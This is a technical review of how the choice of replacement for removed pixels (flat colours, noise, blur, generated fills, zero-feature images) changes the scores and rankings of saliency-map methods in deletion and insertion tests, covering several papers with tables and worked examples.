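Maps made with training images transferred best, losing an average of about 16 thousandths on the other three tests, compared with 45 to 51 for the other maps. They lost almost nothing when the test used the mean colour, but mean-colour maps lost 65 thousandths when the test used training images. A linear model would respond to both replacements alike on average, so the larger loss must come from the network's nonlinear response to the pieces of other photographs.

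A mismatch had a much smaller effect with deletion alone. The largest loss was 14.7 thousandths and the average was about 8, compared with 40 for SRG. Most of the advantage from matching therefore came from the insertion half of the score. SRG made rankings of the six other methods more consistent, but it also gave occlusion methods more credit for matching the test.

Blücher and colleagues then compared the major methods twice, once using SRG with the automatic fill and once using the deletion gain with diffusion, which has a high R-OMS. Both comparisons used the standard ResNet-50 and 25 regions.

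| Method | SRG, automatic fill | Deletion gain, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, best replacement shown | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| LRP | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gradient averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Gradient | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.05 | 0.02 |

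PredDiff removes one region from the complete photograph, as the sliding patch does, and ArchAttribute adds one region to a fully replaced image. Shapley values average over these two extremes and everything in between, which probably explains why they do better than either method. PredDiff and ArchAttribute both used the automatic fill in the first test and training images in the second.

Blücher and colleagues found it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values beat every other kind of method on SRG. The second column gives less reason for reassurance, because LRP scored between the two versions of Shapley values there. None of the Shapley maps matched that column's test, since diffusion takes too much computation to use for Shapley values. The columns have different scales, but the change in order suggests that the lead of Shapley values over LRP depends partly on the test.

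Other choices can change a method's score as much as the choice of replacement does. Taking absolute values raised gradient × input from 0.05 to 0.19 on SRG, a larger change than any mismatch caused in the Shapley maps' scores. Averaging over noisy copies improved the plain gradient's score but lowered that of integrated gradients from 0.23 to 0.12.

### Black and grey patches in Atari games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) found a much stronger effect of matching in tests on networks that play Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Each network receives the last four frames as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels and estimates the future reward for every possible action.

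They used an insertion test because they considered deletion too similar to how occlusion methods make their maps. The test starts with a black screen or uniform random noise and restores 84 pixels at a time. The score is the estimated reward for the chosen action divided by the estimate for the complete screen, so it can be above 1 or below 0.

Huber and colleagues made sliding-patch maps with black patches and with grey ones, keeping the other settings the same. They scored both on 1,000 screens from each game. A higher score is better:

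| Game | Replacement in the test | Black-patch map | Grey-patch map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Black | 3.08 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Pac-Man | Noise | 0.54 | 2.98 | 0.85 |
| Frostbite | Black | 5.65 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite | Noise | 0.56 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders | Black | 1.01 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Space Invaders | Noise | −0.70 | 0.07 | −1.10 |
| Breakout | Black | 3.16 | 1.99 | 2.13 |
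| Breakout | Noise | −0.72 | −0.83 | −2.21 |

In three of the four games, changing the replacement used in the test reversed which map was better. In Pac-Man and Frostbite, the mismatched map did worse than a random one.

Grey patches may have done so well in the noise test because, in a linear model, uniform noise has the same effect on average as mid-grey. The exception is Breakout, where black patches did slightly better even in this test.

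The effect may be larger than on ImageNet because most Atari backgrounds are close to black. A black patch removes a ghost or a ball but hardly changes an empty part of the screen, while a grey patch adds a bright object wherever it is placed. The sliding patches were also only 2 pixels wide, whereas the Shapley values used 25 large regions. The sizes of the scores can't be compared directly because the Atari scores aren't limited to between 0 and 1.

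Blurring pixels instead of filling them with a flat colour didn't avoid the problem. SARFA, a method designed for game-playing networks, looks for pixels that affect the chosen action more than they affect the alternatives. Huber and colleagues scored its Pac-Man maps by how much better the network rated the chosen action than the screen in general. When the test replaced pixels with black, SARFA scored 1.70 using black and 0.23 using blur. When the test replaced them with noise, SARFA scored −0.74 using black and 1.12 using blur.

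Huber and colleagues had tried to prevent such reversals by choosing each method's settings for their average performance on both tests. RISE came closest to working under all conditions, but it scored well below the methods whose replacement suited the test. The team therefore advises researchers to decide which kind of change to the screen matters for their application, then choose a replacement that produces it.

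## Eleven baselines and the trade-off between removing information and keeping images familiar

A good baseline removes the information in the covered pixels but leaves an image on which the network's output is still meaningful. Picard and colleagues measured both properties for eleven baselines in a paper dated June 2024 and posted in December 2025. They found that baselines that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, so they designed a separate baseline for each network to reduce this trade-off.

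| What fills the gap | Baselines |
|---|---|
| One colour | Zero, dataset mean, median colour, the photograph's own average, a random colour |
| Noise | Uniform, normal |
| Shuffled pixels | Pixels from anywhere in the photograph, pixels from nearby |
| Scrambled waves | Shuffled strengths, shuffled positions |

The two baselines in the last row are made by splitting a photograph into broad and fine wave patterns of light and dark. One shuffles the strengths of the waves (their magnitudes) and the other shuffles their positions (their phases). None of the eleven baselines is a blurred copy of the photograph, although the original insertion test starts from one.

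### Unstable deletion and stable insertion

Picard and colleagues made saliency maps for ResNet50V2, a later version of ResNet-50, using more than 15 attribution methods with the default settings of a software library. They scored these maps with each baseline. The deletion ranking changed strongly from one baseline to another, but the insertion ranking, which they tested on about 14,000 maps, stayed much the same. On a vision transformer, with nine baselines and about 6,000 maps, the deletion ranking was just as unstable, and the insertion ranking was less stable than on the ResNet. They compare the rankings in charts and report no rank correlation, so it is hard to say how large these differences are.

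Insertion isn't stable in general. In the 40 setups of Blücher and colleagues, it produced 23 rankings and deletion only 17.

According to Picard and colleagues, insertion looks stable because it starts from an image unlike anything in the training data. The methods that do best are those that produce an image familiar to the network in the fewest steps, and this may depend little on which unfamiliar image they start from. A stable ranking would then show which maps do this fastest, not which maps best identify the pixels that the network's original prediction depends on.

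Another possible explanation is R-OMS, the average class score under random removal. When it is low, methods' scores can differ only a little on deletion but a lot on insertion. Flat colours, noise and shuffled pixels probably give a low R-OMS on a ResNet, so Blücher and colleagues would predict an unstable deletion ranking and a stable insertion ranking. Vision transformers are more robust to covered areas, which would explain why the insertion ranking became less stable there, but the deletion ranking should then have become more stable, and it didn't. Moreover, the limits on how much scores can differ apply to probabilities, whereas Picard and colleagues scored logits, so this explanation is at best partial.

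### Where 80 per cent of the score comes from

To measure how unfamiliar an image is to a network, Picard and colleagues used a method from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. ResNet-50 turns every image into 2,048 numbers, called features, just before its last layer calculates the class scores. The distance score compares these features with those of the training photographs and keeps the smallest distance:

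distance(X) = min over j of ‖z(X) − z_j‖

Here z(X) is the list of the network's features for image X, and z_j is the list for training photograph j. A large distance means that no training photograph has features similar to those of X.

Picard and colleagues calculated this distance at every step of both tests. They report that, on average, 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score comes from images close to the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly measures how the network handles unfamiliar images. They think deletion could be reliable if the baseline removed information precisely enough.

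They appear to have chosen the 80 per cent figure in advance rather than measured it. Their chart marks the steps in which 80 per cent of each curve's area builds up and shows the distances at those steps, but they don't state a distance beyond which an image counts as out of distribution. Sun and colleagues do set such a limit, typically the distance within which 95 per cent of familiar images fall. Using that limit, they could have measured the share directly.

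Much of the contrast between the two tests also follows from the shape of the curves, so any good map will show this contrast whatever the baseline. Suppose a good map's deletion curve falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 20 per cent of the pixels, and its insertion curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the same share. Deletion then accumulates 80 per cent of the area under its curve in the first 11 per cent of the steps, when nearly all of the photograph is still visible. Insertion takes 82 per cent of its steps to accumulate the same share, and 44 per cent of its area comes from images that are at least half baseline.

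A ranking depends on the gaps between curves, and these gaps can arise at different steps from most of the area under the curves. Suppose a poorer map has to remove 60 per cent of the pixels before the output reaches 0. The good map leads it by 0.2 on deletion, and two thirds of this lead arises after the first 20 per cent of the pixels have gone. On insertion, with mirrored curves, the whole lead arises while the baseline still fills at least 40 per cent of the image. Insertion compares methods on more heavily altered images, as Picard and colleagues argue, but deletion also compares them on photographs that are no longer nearly intact.

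### Removing evidence without adding any

Picard and colleagues measured the other property, removal of information, by how far the logits fall as the baseline replaces the photograph. They count a lower average logit as better removal, reasoning that evidence in the image activates features, which push up the logits.

A fall in the logits isn't always a loss of information, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logits for dog, cat and car drop from (8, 2, 2) to (4, −2, −2), the logit for "dog" halves but its probability stays at 99.5 per cent.

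Picard and colleagues plotted how much evidence each of eleven baselines removed against how far it moved the images from the training photographs. The baselines that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest, and none did well at both removing evidence and keeping the images familiar.

Some trade-off may be unavoidable on ImageNet. Every training photograph carries one of the 1,000 labels, so nearly every image the network has seen contains evidence for at least one class. An image with no such evidence is therefore unusual for the network, even if it looks natural to a person.

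The two measures are not sufficient on their own. Replacing a dog with a whole photograph of a car would remove the evidence for "dog" and keep the image close to the training data, but it would also add evidence for "car". Picard and colleagues therefore also require that an image consisting only of the baseline give nearly equal logits for all classes. This is stricter than the usual condition for a neutral baseline, which concerns only the class being explained. Several of the eight baseline images they tested failed this requirement because ResNet50V2 confidently assigned them a class.

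### Ten baselines for the symmetric score

The symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the insertion score minus the deletion score, had reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 setups to seven. Picard and colleagues calculated it for 12 attribution methods and ten baselines on ResNet50V2, using the same 14,000 maps, and found that the ranking still changed with the baseline. They say SRG is as unstable as deletion and insertion, which is odd because they had just found insertion stable on this network.

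The SRG ranking can change with the baseline even when the insertion ranking doesn't. Suppose method A scores 6.0 on insertion and method B scores 5.8, whatever the baseline. If A has a deletion score of 2.0 with zeros and 3.0 with noise, while B has 2.5 with both, A has the higher SRG with zeros (4.0 against 3.3) but the lower one with noise (3.0 against 3.3). The deletion scores determine the SRG ranking here because the methods differ by 0.5 on deletion and only 0.2 on insertion.

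Picard and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the earlier result to the test by Blücher and colleagues, which they say lacked baselines that remove a lot of information. This explanation doesn't fit the 40 setups in that test well. The setups included pieces of other photographs, which removed enough information to lower the class score quickly, though they didn't include noise or shuffled pixels.

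Differences in the attribution methods may matter more. Twelve methods form 66 pairs that can change places, while the seven maps that Blücher and colleagues ranked form only 21. The newer set may include occlusion methods such as RISE, which the older set lacks and which can score higher on SRG when they use the same replacement as the test. Scoring logits instead of probabilities could also change the balance between the two halves of SRG. Running both sets of methods on both sets of baselines would show which difference is responsible, but neither paper does this.

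Given this result, a researcher who uses SRG to rank a new set of methods still can't assume that the order will be the same for every replacement.

### Two meanings of a high class score

The two teams also disagree about what a good replacement does. If the network still recognises a dog after half of the photograph has been replaced, Blücher and colleagues consider the replacement reliable, while Picard and colleagues take the high score as a sign that it removed too little information. The result fits both readings, because the evidence for the dog could come from the visible half or from whatever fills the other half.

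An invented example shows how the end of the curve can help. The table gives the probability of "dog" as three replacements cover random parts of a photograph:

| Replacement | None covered | Half covered | All covered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fill that the network ignores | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| A fill that distracts the network | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| A weak blur | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

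The first fill is the best for testing a map because the score stays high while half of the dog is visible and drops to zero once none of it is. Choosing the fill with the highest average would select the weak blur instead, and choosing the one with the lowest would select the distracting fill.

This check can't settle every case. A generative model that continues the surroundings can restore a hidden cue, such as the snow behind a husky, yet produce nothing like a husky when it has no photograph to continue. Picard and colleagues therefore want a baseline that doesn't depend on the photograph.

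### An image that activates no features

One proposed baseline is an image for which all the features just before the last layer are zero. The last layer computes each class score by multiplying the features by its weights and adding a constant, the bias. When the features are zero, each score equals its bias, so the image contributes nothing to the scores. An all-zero input doesn't produce zero features, because the earlier layers have biases too.

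Finding such an image takes a search, which works as follows.

1. Calculate the average strength of each wave pattern over the training photographs, and keep these strengths fixed. This gives the image a natural balance of broad shapes and fine detail.
2. Choose a position for each wave and add the waves up to form an image.
3. Run the network on the image and add up the squares of its features.
4. Adjust the positions to make this sum smaller, and repeat.

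In symbols, the search looks for the phases φ that minimise

‖z(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))‖²

where r holds the fixed strengths and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. The technique comes from feature visualisation, which normally searches for images that activate part of a network as strongly as possible.

Picard and colleagues made such images for nine networks, and the results differ greatly. The architecture, the training data and the alterations to the training photographs all affect which image a network treats as empty. On their two measures, the new baseline offers a better compromise than the existing ones, because it lowers the logits more effectively while staying closer to the training data. They acknowledge that the search may not find the best possible image.

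The method requires access to the network's internal features, so a carmaker that can only query a supplier's network couldn't use it. It also produces a different baseline for each network, so a difference between two networks' deletion scores could come from their baselines as well as from their maps.

### Does the distance favour this image?

The distance measure favours a zero-feature image by construction. If z(X) = 0, the formula reduces to

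distance(X) = min over j of ‖z_j‖

which is the length of the shortest feature list in the training set. One training photograph with weak features is enough to make this distance small. Picard and colleagues mention the limit themselves, as an advantage of their baseline.

Measuring an image's familiarity by its distance from the nearest training photograph in feature space can mislead. Suppose a network has only two features, and its training photographs have features (3, 4) and (12, 5). An image with features (0, 0) is 5 away from the nearest one. A new photograph with features (20, 8) is 8.5 away from its nearest neighbour, so it counts as less familiar than the zero-feature image. Yet its features are in nearly the same proportion as those of the second training photograph, so it probably shows the same kind of object more clearly.

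Sun and colleagues avoid this by dividing each feature vector by its length before measuring distances. The new photograph is then only 0.014 from its neighbour. They report that familiar images usually have longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, so raw distances between familiar images can be large. In a test on ImageNet, normalising lowered the detector's rate of wrongly accepting unfamiliar images by 61 percentage points. *COMBOOD* (2026), a newer detector of this kind, also normalises the features by length.

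The limit that Picard and colleagues give for their baseline holds only for raw features, which implies that they didn't normalize them. A perfect version of their image would have only zero features, and normalizing those would mean dividing zero by zero. For a nearly perfect version, the result would depend on the small feature values that remain. In the two-feature example, remaining values of (0.03, 0.04) point in the same direction as the first training photograph and give a distance of 0, while (0.1, 0) gives 0.39. Picard and colleagues also used the single nearest photograph, whereas Sun and colleagues used the 1,000th nearest on ImageNet, which makes the result less dependent on one unusual training image.

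Weak features can even be a sign that an image is unfamiliar. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight image or text datasets, with inputs that differed increasingly from the training data. The predictions tended to move towards the constant answer that would be best if the input were unknown. For rotated digits and noisy photographs, the features in the later layers shrank, so the networks' built-in constants increasingly determined the output. An image with zero features would be the extreme case. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, so weak features don't prove that an image is unfamiliar.

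The same results support the other half of the design. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found that the constants alone usually give an output close to the class frequencies in the training data. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, so a model given a zero-feature image should spread its probability almost evenly over all of them, which is what Picard and colleagues want from a baseline.

The distance measure can also identify some bad baselines. Any image with very weak features lies near the zero-feature image, so its raw distance must be small. A baseline with a large distance must therefore activate the network's features strongly, which is consistent with ResNet50V2 confidently classifying plain colours and noise. However, the measure can't distinguish a familiar image from one that barely activates the network's features.

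The new baseline's good position in the trade-off therefore mostly confirms that the search came close to its target of zero features. Zero features guarantee both a limited distance and logits that carry no information from the image. A measure of familiarity that doesn't use the length of the same features would provide stronger evidence.

### Would the rankings become more stable?

Picard and colleagues' results support the claim that the new baseline improves the trade-off, but they don't show how attribution methods rank under it. Wang and Wang had already argued that a drop in score reflects both lost information and the effect of unfamiliar images. A baseline that reduces the second effect should therefore make rankings more reliable, but how much it changes them remains untested.

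Even with a perfect zero-feature image as the baseline, the network receives the baseline alone only at the last step of a deletion test. At every earlier step, its input is part photograph and part baseline. A piece of the optimised image could add edges or textures that activate features when surrounded by the rest of the photograph, just as a single black pixel can look like a dark stripe to the three-pixel classifier.

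There may also be many such images for each network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features to bring to zero, so searches from different starting points could end at different images. Comparing the rankings from several optimised baselines for one network would show whether this matters in practice. If the rankings disagreed as much as those from black and noise do, the new baseline would only replace the choice of colour with a choice of starting point.

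*BEE*, by Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, searches for the explanation baseline that does best on whichever score the user chooses. If an optimised image replaced the test's baseline, such a method could adapt by searching for the explanation baseline that does best on the new test.

No direct reply to Picard and colleagues seems to have appeared in 2026, and papers from that year still use different baselines. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) fills removed pixels with mean values, and *Learn to Rank* starts insertion from a blank image. *FRInGe* (2026) uses one blurred copy for both deletion and insertion, averaging over squares of 23 by 23 pixels on a 224 by 224 image. It cites the original RISE protocol for this, although that protocol used blur only for insertion. Møller and colleagues score methods with more than one replacement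 because they expect the results to depend on which one is used.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, question whether all such disagreements have a technical solution. They argue that faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate but does not specify what the explanation claims. The deletion metric tests the claim that the prediction depends on the marked pixels, and the insertion metric tests the claim that those pixels are enough to support it. A map can therefore pass one test and fail the other without a measurement error in either result. They say the baseline that replaces removed features may be part of the claim or part of the measurement, depending on the setting.

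Picard and colleagues mostly treat the baseline's influence as part of the measurement, which a better baseline can correct. In Shanklin and colleagues' main example, choosing a baseline is closer to choosing what the explanation claims. A US lender has to tell an applicant the principal reasons for refusing credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed replacing the applicant's values with those of an approved reference profile, so that each reason explains part of the gap between the applicant and an approval. Even here, the official guidance mentions two possible comparisons, one with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark and one with all applicants. The lender at least knows the purpose of the comparison, but a researcher who asks why a network recognised a dog often has no equivalent of an approved applicant.

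## Filling the gap with generated or re-rendered content

A researcher can fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model instead of pixels from a fixed baseline image. If a patch hides part of a blue sky, the model fills it with more sky, without adding a grey square or new edges. The image looks natural, so the classifier's output should be more meaningful. But the fill depends on the rest of the photograph, which changes what the map measures.

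### Conditional and marginal replacement

A realistic fill can come from either of two distributions. The conditional distribution describes what the hidden pixels could be, given the visible ones. The marginal distribution describes what they could be across all images, regardless of the visible ones in this image. For the hole in the sky, a conditional fill is nearly always sky, while a marginal fill is whatever another photograph has in that place, such as grass or a face.

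In both cases, the score without a region r is an average over possible fills:

f(without r) = average of f(visible pixels, fill)

Conditional and marginal replacement differ only in the distribution that fills are drawn from, which is p(fill | visible pixels) for conditional replacement and p(fill) for marginal replacement. In the benchmark by Blücher and colleagues, pieces of random training photographs are marginal fills, while the diffusion model approximates the conditional distribution. A fixed baseline image is a limiting case of marginal replacement, with only one possible fill.

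Covert and colleagues note that the marginal and conditional distributions are the same if all features are independent. Pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the choice of distribution matters. According to *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), marginal replacement can create unrealistic combinations that force the model to extrapolate, while conditional replacement avoids them but answers a different question.

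### Six fills in one search

In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) tested conditional fills with a method called FIDO. It searches for the smallest set of original pixels that keeps the class score high when a fill replaces the rest.

1. Give every pixel a probability of staying visible, starting at 0.5.
2. Draw a batch of random masks from these probabilities.
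3. Fill the hidden pixels and run the classifier.
4. Adjust the probabilities to raise the class score while keeping fewer pixels, and repeat for 300 batches.

The final probabilities are the saliency map. One photograph takes about a minute.

Chang and colleagues compared six fills on a ResNet, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The mean colour, blur and random colours did not depend on the mask. The local average, the variational autoencoder (an older kind of image generator) and CA-GAN (a network trained to complete images) used the visible pixels.

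The maps were scored on two measures, and lower is better for both. Localisation error is the share of photographs in which a box around the important pixels fails to match the hand-drawn box. For the saliency metric, the photograph is cropped to the box around the important pixels, enlarged and classified. The score is the logarithm of the box's share of the image (shares below 5 per cent count as 5 per cent) minus the logarithm of the class probability. A box that covers a fifth of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores ln 0.2 − ln 0.8 = −1.39.

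| Fill | Saliency metric | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Local average | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA-GAN | −0.021 | 57.0% |

CA-GAN scored best on the saliency metric and worst on localisation error. Its maps also had the smallest share of important pixels outside the hand-drawn box, so they probably marked only a small part of the object. Chang and colleagues expected this, because a few pixels can be enough for the classifier. The saliency metric is useful evidence here because it doesn't replace any pixels, so maps can't gain an advantage from a matching fill. However, a box in the middle of every photograph scored 0.414 on it, better than all the fills except CA-GAN.

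The CA-GAN maps again did best in a removal test that also used CA-GAN as the replacement. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these maps may be better suited to that test. But using the same fill for the maps and the test doesn't by itself explain why maps made with the other two fills that used visible pixels also beat those made with simple fills.

Chang and colleagues found that CA-GAN worked less well in Fong and Vedaldi's existing search method than in FIDO. Fong and Vedaldi's masks can be partly transparent, but an inpainting network needs each pixel marked as present or missing, so the masks had to be thresholded. Depending on the threshold, the saliency metric (lower is better) ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 on 1,000 photographs, compared with −0.092 for FIDO with CA-GAN.

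### Inpainting in three existing methods

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, also used CA-GAN, which they call DeepFill-v1, but for an easier task. FIDO keeps the object and uses the network to generate the background, which on bird photographs produced backgrounds containing feathers and beaks. Agarwal and Nguyen instead removed the object and used the network to extend the background into the gap, which is closer to the task it was trained on.

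They used the inpainting network as the fill in the sliding patch, LIME, and their simplified version of Fong and Vedaldi's method, which they call MP2. The original sliding patch and LIME used grey, and the original MP2 used blur. Only the fill differed between the original and inpainting versions of each method. They tested two ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a collection of scenes, with 2,000 photographs for each. In the table, the first number is for the original fill and the second is for inpainting, and lower numbers are better.

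| Method | Localisation error, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.9% → 39.0% | 0.200 → 0.177 | 0.256 → 0.194 |
| LIME | 28.1% → 26.6% | 0.136 → 0.117 | 0.192 → 0.158 |
| MP2 | 24.4% → 24.0% | 0.153 → 0.131 | 0.198 → 0.187 |

Inpainting improved every result, though the localisation gain for MP2 amounts to only about seven photographs. The deletion test replaced pixels with zeros, which probably means the same grey that the original sliding patch and LIME used. If so, the maps made with grey had the advantage of a matching replacement, which makes inpainting's better deletion scores more convincing.

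Agarwal and Nguyen state that MP2 with inpainting had the best deletion scores of all the methods, but in their own results LIME with inpainting had lower (better) scores on both datasets.

They also covered the birds in 1,000 photographs. Inception-v3 still named the right species in 26.4 per cent of the photographs with blur, 13.3 per cent with grey, 8.9 per cent with inpainting and 4.4 per cent with noise. The paper's summary says both blurred and greyed-out objects remain three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, but this is true only of blur. Noise lowered accuracy most, perhaps because it adds evidence for other classes as well as hiding the bird.

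### Whether inpainting made the maps steadier

Agarwal and Nguyen varied one setting of each method and compared the resulting maps, using 1,000 photographs from each dataset. The table shows the average similarity between the maps on ImageNet.

| Setting varied | SSIM, original fill | SSIM, inpainting | Rank correlation, original fill | Rank correlation, inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch size, 5 to 53 pixels | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
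| LIME's seed, 50 superpixels | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| LIME's seed, 150 superpixels | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| MP2's mask size | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Inpainting made LIME clearly less sensitive to the random seed than filling with grey did. With grey, the classifier gave about a fifth of LIME's masked images one of three labels (jigsaw puzzle, maze or the mushroom hen-of-the-wood), and the score for the right class was often near zero whatever the mask hid. With inpainting, the labels were spread almost evenly, and the score fell mainly when a distinctive feature disappeared, such as the eye in one photograph of a dog.

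The sliding patch is an exception. Its rank correlation fell from 0.40 to 0.32 on ImageNet and from 0.45 to 0.33 on Places365. The fall is real, because an average over 1,000 photographs is accurate to about 0.01. Agarwal and Nguyen call the two versions equal because the standard deviations are large, at 0.2 to 0.3, but these measure the spread between photographs. A small inpainted patch hardly changes the picture, so the maps may be almost blank. Such maps would have a high SSIM, but the order of their pixels would be mostly noise.

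Lindl and colleagues found that inpainting in LIME can rebuild the object it is meant to remove, because superpixels often miss a thin strip along the object's edge that the inpainting network can use. Enlarging the mask by a few pixels hides the strip. In their examples, the classifier's confidence then fell much further.

### Diffusion models in newer tests

Diffusion models produce more convincing fills than these older networks, and in the benchmark of 40 setups their fills kept the original class recognisable for longest. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) used a diffusion model to score maps in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They remove the 10 to 50 per cent of the photograph that a map ranks highest and fill the gap using Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, prompted with the name of the classifier's second choice for the photograph.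 The map scores only if the prediction changes to that class, so a change to another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle", doesn't count.

On the CNNs, tests with deleted, blurred or mean-coloured pixels ranked SmoothGrad first, while the new test favoured Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method. The pixels SmoothGrad marks as important are scattered, and Cohen and colleagues suspect that it scored well on the older tests because altering those pixels produced unfamiliar images. On ResNet-50, the new test also separated real maps from random ones more clearly, with an average gap of 0.49 against 0.22 to 0.43 for the older tests. On a vision transformer, it had no clear advantage over blurring or mean-coloured pixels.

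The new test measures something different, though, because the prompt names another class. The fill adds evidence for that class as well as removing evidence for the original one, so a map can score well by marking a place where Stable Diffusion can easily paint the new object. The points also depend on a second map of the altered image, made with the same attribution method that the test is meant to judge. The test only works for classes that Stable Diffusion can draw recognisably, which for ResNet-50 was 661 of 1,000.

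Cohen and colleagues also asked 22 people to choose between maps when the tests disagreed, and the participants mostly preferred the map that scored better on the new test. This shows that the preferred maps look sensible, but if a network relies on the road to recognise a car, a faithful map would highlight the road and would not look sensible.

A generated fill also reflects what the generator has learned. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) removes objects from scenes to see which ones matter to descriptions by people and by vision-language models, which take images and text. To check whether its results depended on the generator, it regenerated all 1,306 altered scenes with an older type of inpainting network, and it still found a significant difference between people and models. Researchers who use generated fills for saliency maps could run the same check,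 though two generators may share a tendency, such as extending the surroundings into the gap.

### The husky in the snow

The main objection to conditional fills is based on this tendency. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies only by the snow behind them. A faithful map marks the snow, so a deletion test removes the snow first. Because the husky and some snow are still visible, the inpainting model fills the gap with more snow. The image still contains the evidence, so the classifier's score stays high and the faithful map gets a poor result. If the test removes the dog instead, the model may fill that gap with snow too, which adds evidence.

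Picard and colleagues also show that a diffusion model rebuilt nearly the same picture from two very different masks, one of scattered random pixels and one with more structure. The two corresponding saliency maps would therefore get nearly the same deletion score. This is why the researchers want a baseline that doesn't depend on the photograph, although they acknowledge that better conditional fills may be developed.

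One reply is that the conditional score measures something legitimate, which is how much a region adds to what the rest of the picture already shows. If the visible half of a field is white, the hidden half adds little. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines the value of a set of features this way, as the model's expected output when only those features are known, and calls this version of Shapley values standard.

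An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. A photograph has a dog in the middle and a background region on each side. The classifier ignores the dog, and its score for "husky" is the fraction of background regions that contain snow, which is 1 here. In the training photographs, snow covers both background regions or neither. It appears in half of all the photographs, but in 90 per cent of those with a husky.

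| Replacement and method | Left | Right | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, one region removed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Marginal, Shapley values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Conditional, one region removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional, Shapley values | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

With marginal replacement, the left side loses its snow half the time, which lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. With conditional replacement, the snow on the right guarantees snow on the left, so removing one region never changes the score, and the map is blank even though the classifier uses only snow.

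Conditional Shapley values do give importance to the snow, because they also consider cases in which both sides are hidden, but they give some to the dog as well. When both sides are hidden, the expected score is 0.5. Revealing the dog first raises it to 0.9 because a husky makes snow likely, even though changing the dog would never change the score.

Conditional fills also weaken the deletion test. If we add up the expected scores after each removal, a map that ranks the snow first gets 1.75 with marginal fills, and one that ranks the dog first gets 2.25. With conditional fills, the totals are 2.4 and 2.5. The snow-first map still has the lower, better total, but the difference shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1, which a little noise could reverse.

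Marginal replacement is therefore the more direct way to find out what the network uses, such as a shortcut like the snow, although it produces less familiar images. Users who want to know how much a hidden part of the picture would have changed the prediction need conditional replacement.

Conditional fills also work well for cues that can't be predicted from their surroundings. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion to look for backdoor triggers, which are patterns that an attacker has trained a classifier to associate with a chosen label. It fills in one region at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. Nothing else in the picture suggests that a trigger belongs there, so the fill should remove it, whereas a fill would tend to replace snow behind a husky with more snow.

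### Birds with removable parts

With a synthetic image, a researcher doesn't have to guess what is behind an object. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) introduces a dataset of computer-drawn birds with five removable parts: beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of parts, and the images vary in viewpoint, lighting and background objects. To remove a beak, the researchers render the scene again without it, so the new image shows whatever the beak was hiding.

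The 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts, so such birds aren't out of distribution for the network. An incomplete bird can fit several species, and its training label gives equal probability to every species that has all the remaining parts.

Removing each part in turn shows how much the network's score for the species depends on that part. Hesse and colleagues compare the resulting drops in score with the importance that a saliency map gives each part. Their correctness score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the two, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no correlation. They also measure completeness (whether the map marks the parts that the prediction needs without marking irrelevant ones) and contrastivity (whether maps for different species mark different parts). The table shows the average of the three scores on 500 test images, where higher is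 better.

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

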